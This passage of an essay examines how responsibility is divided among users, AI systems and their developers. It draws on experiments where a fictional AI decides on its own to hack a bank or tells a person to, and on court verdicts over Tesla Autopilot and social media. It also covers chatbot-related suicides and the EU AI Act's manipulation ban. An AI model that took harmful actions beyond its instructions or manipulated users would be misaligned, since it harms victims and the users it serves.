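Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge responsibility without an entropy formula, as juries and voters do. They ran five experiments in which people from the UK and US read a story about an AI that hacked accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result.

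In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causality and Brown 42. The second experiment varied who made the decisions:

| Who chose what | Causality: AI | Causality: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
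| Human chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI carried out the hacking in every version, but participants saw the human as the main cause when the human had told it to hack the bank. Once the AI chose the method, it made little difference whether it had also chosen the goal. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for the party that acted knowingly and freely. When the human gave the order, the gap between the human and the AI was twice as wide for blame as for causality, so participants distinguished causing harm from deserving blame.

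The third experiment is the closest to persuasion, because the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. When the AI explicitly told the person to hack the bank, participants rated the person's causality at about 83 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of hacking, the ratings were 92 for the person and less than 30 for the AI. People may therefore hold users largely responsible for what they do on a chatbot's advice. But robbing a bank is obviously wrong, and a user who receives a flattering verdict on a partner has no such clear sign that acting on it would be a mistake.

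The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the safety tests. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially where the AI had chosen the method, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans.

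That explanation does not fit the last experiment well. In this experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the user's causality score was 25 with two components, compared with 51 with a single AI. The user did the same thing in both versions, and the second component did not add another human. The scores come from separate groups of participants, and the later group was several years older on average, but the difference is large. The responsibility people assign to a user seems to depend partly on how many other parties are in the story.

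These experiments involved hacking, not persuasion, and the victims were a bank and its customers. When a chatbot steers someone into a bad decision, the user often both contributes to the harm and suffers it, and people may judge a victim more gently or blame them for being gullible. Participants also knew exactly what each party had done, whereas in a real case of steering nobody can be sure what the user would have decided alone.

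### How courts divide fault

Most American states use comparative fault to divide damages when a plaintiff shares responsibility for the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The judge then reduces the damages by the plaintiff's percentage of responsibility. If a user lost $10,000 by following a chatbot's advice and the jury assigned the user 30% of the responsibility, the company would pay $7,000.

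A company that says "you could have checked" must also prove that the user should have checked. Even assigning the user a high percentage of the fault would establish negligence, which is different from consent. Courts treat knowingly accepting a danger separately, as assumption of risk, although many states now count some forms of it as part of comparative fault.

#### The Tesla verdict

Courts have had more practice dividing responsibility between user and system with driver-assistance systems than with chatbots. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend.

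In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's third of the compensation came to more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people.

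Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, in a decision made public in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that a company should not pay punitive damages when the driver ignored repeated warnings and bore most of the fault.

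The jury assigned McGee 67% of the responsibility by comparing how far each party had fallen short, not how much of the crash each had physically caused. The crash would not have happened if he had watched the road, and on the plaintiffs' account a better design would also have prevented it. Even if McGee knowingly accepted the risks of relying on Autopilot, he could accept them only for himself, and the two people he hit had not accepted them. The partner who receives a message drafted by a chatbot is in a similar position to those two people.

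The Marquette article notes that if McGee had been the one injured, the same share of the fault would have meant collecting nothing from Tesla in most states. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which a driver who had been drinking sued over a fatal crash and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Users whom an AI system has steered into harming themselves would be in the position of an injured driver, so in most states they would collect nothing if a jury put most of the fault on them.

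#### The social media verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. She had used their platforms compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Good Morning America reports a split of 70% for Meta and 30% for YouTube.

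These percentages leave no share for Kaley because the jury wasn't asked to assign her one. The damages *Verdict Form* has lines only for Meta and YouTube, with an instruction that the total must be 100%. California's standard form for cases in which the plaintiff's negligence is at issue, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence*, includes a line for the plaintiff. The verdict therefore doesn't measure how responsible users are for their scrolling.

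The jury's other answers on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta are more relevant to consent. The jury found that Meta knew or should have known both that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way and that users would not realise the danger. It also found that Meta failed to warn users adequately. People can't give informed consent to a danger they don't know about. But the finding concerns users in general, and the form had no question about what Kaley herself had understood. Her age when she started is a separate reason to doubt that she could have consented.

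The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026). Other cases have ended without a jury dividing the fault. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny* reports that the next plaintiff in Los Angeles settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes another settlement in October. A settlement reflects what each side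 feared from a trial, so even a very large one is weak evidence of how much of the fault was the user's.

#### Chatbots and the misuse defence

Carro and Lagnado open their paper with two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Both families sued the chatbot companies. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It cited its terms of use, which required people under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing the safety measures.

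This defence uses the terms of use as evidence about responsibility, not to claim that Adam consented to the chatbot's influence. The company can say that it never agreed to a use that broke its rules. But breaking a rule doesn't show that the user understood the danger or was in a state to accept it, and a teenager in a suicidal crisis is among the users least able to do either. The defence is also weaker if the company could foresee the misuse. The jury in Kaley's case had to consider how minors would foreseeably use Instagram, and a company that knows teenagers confide in its chatbot would face much the same question.

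### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain manipulative systems outright, whereas comparative fault divides the cost after the harm. The main ban on manipulation has four parts, and a system breaks it only if all of them apply:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
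2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

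Consent is not one of the four parts, and the article has no general exception for users who agreed to the influence, so a company can't avoid the ban just by getting people to click "I agree". Consent matters indirectly, through the second part, because someone who understood a technique and invited it may still have been able to make an informed decision. In the Act's introductory notes, explicit consent is also one of the conditions for lawfully using such techniques in medical treatment, such as psychological therapy.

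The significant-harm requirement excludes most of the steering that experiments have measured. The chatbot that disparaged rival e-books may well have been deceptive, and it changed many readers' choices, but ending up with a free book they might not have picked is hardly significant harm. The guilt-inducing reminders in a language app would be lawful for the same reason, with or without the learner's permission. A video feed that disrupts someone's sleep for months could do significant harm, but a regulator would still have to show that its ranking was purposefully manipulative and didn't just predict what people would watch.

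The third part of the test, like a randomised trial, concerns what would have happened otherwise. A difference between trial groups may be enough for a regulator, since the article covers distorting the behaviour of groups as well as individuals. It would be less useful to a single user seeking compensation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the person protects the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer apply the term to operators whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when they may be unable to do so. They also describe a double bind in which someone has the duty to prevent a bad outcome but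 lacks the authority to prevent it.

Users of AI systems can end up in a similar position. A chatbot company tells them in a notice to check important information, but many people ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know enough to check the answer. A feed's settings menu may hardly change what they see. If something goes wrong, the company can point to the notice or the menu and say that the user was in charge. On this objection, dividing responsibility between user and system is risky because the company doesn't have to answer for any share assigned to the user.

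The Tesla verdict fits the objection only partly. McGee had a duty to watch the road and could have done it, so the jury wasn't blaming him for something beyond his control. But people find it hard to stay attentive when a machine does most of the driving, and designers know this. The jury's division of fault took account of both facts. The objection is stronger against the rule in most states, where an injured driver with 67% of the fault would get nothing. Tesla would then pay that driver nothing for its 33%.

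Freeing users of all responsibility for what they do under an AI system's influence, as some propose, would protect them from unfair blame but deny that they can make their own decisions. If an accusing message that a user wrote with a chatbot's help is entirely the chatbot's doing, then so is a kind one, and the user deserves no credit for it. A company that had to answer for everything its users did would also have good reason to refuse their requests or overrule their choices. Consent would become impossible too, because a person who can't be responsible for accepting an influence can't authorise it.

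Harm to other people is another reason to keep some responsibility with the user. Someone who sends a cruel message to a partner owes them an apology, whoever drafted it, and a chatbot's recommendation is a poor excuse for sending it.

The objection and the reply can both be right, because users differ in how much control they have. It makes sense to hold users responsible for following advice that they could check, knew they should check and had time to check. It makes much less sense when the system hid its purpose or the user was a child. There is also little reason to blame users for not trying a control if most people who try it fail to change the outcome.

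### Whether the shares must add up to 100%

Courts need shares of responsibility that add up to 100% because they are dividing a single sum of money. If the shares came to 150%, the victim would collect more than the loss. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025), a verdict form for comparative negligence cases, requires jurors' percentages to total 100%, as do the forms in California.

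Causal and moral responsibility have no such limit. In the example with the friend and the chatbot, the three scores add up to 2. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, and their causality scores for the AI and the user added up to 122 in the first experiment and 144 when the user ordered the hacking. Two people who together push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame. This somewhat weakens the crumple-zone objection, because outside court a user's responsibility need not reduce the company's.

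A fixed total is still useful for comparing parties, and one way to get it is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance.

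If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. To find the first car's share, we ask how much its failure to brake raised that chance, first supposing that the other car had braked and then supposing that it hadn't:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.20) = 0.64.$$

For the second car, the same calculation gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.60) = 0.24.$$

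The first car has the larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had done their best. Mu and Najib's method attributes that remainder to bad luck, whereas jurors filling in a verdict form have to assign it to someone.

This method also avoids the main flaw in the entropy measure. It compares what the user did with what they could have done, so a capable user who always defers shares responsibility for a bad result, while a user who could not have resisted has none.

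Orchinik and Rand's experiment on political persuasion shows how dividing responsibility might work with real data. Warning people reduced the chatbot's effect by 48.1%. Adding that to the chatbot's 100% gives an impossible total of about 148%. Under the Shapley method, the chatbot's share is the average of its effect on warned people (51.9%) and on unwarned people (100%), which is about 76%. The user's share is the average of what being unwarned adds without a chatbot (nothing) and with one (48.1%), which is about 24%.

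The shares now total 100%. The 24% is the share attributed to the missing warning, so it doesn't mean that users were 24% responsible for being persuaded. The unwarned participants didn't know what the warning would have told them. If the company could have shown it and chose not to, the company is arguably responsible for most of the 24% as well. The calculation divides the effect between two conditions, but someone still has to decide which party had the duty to change each one.
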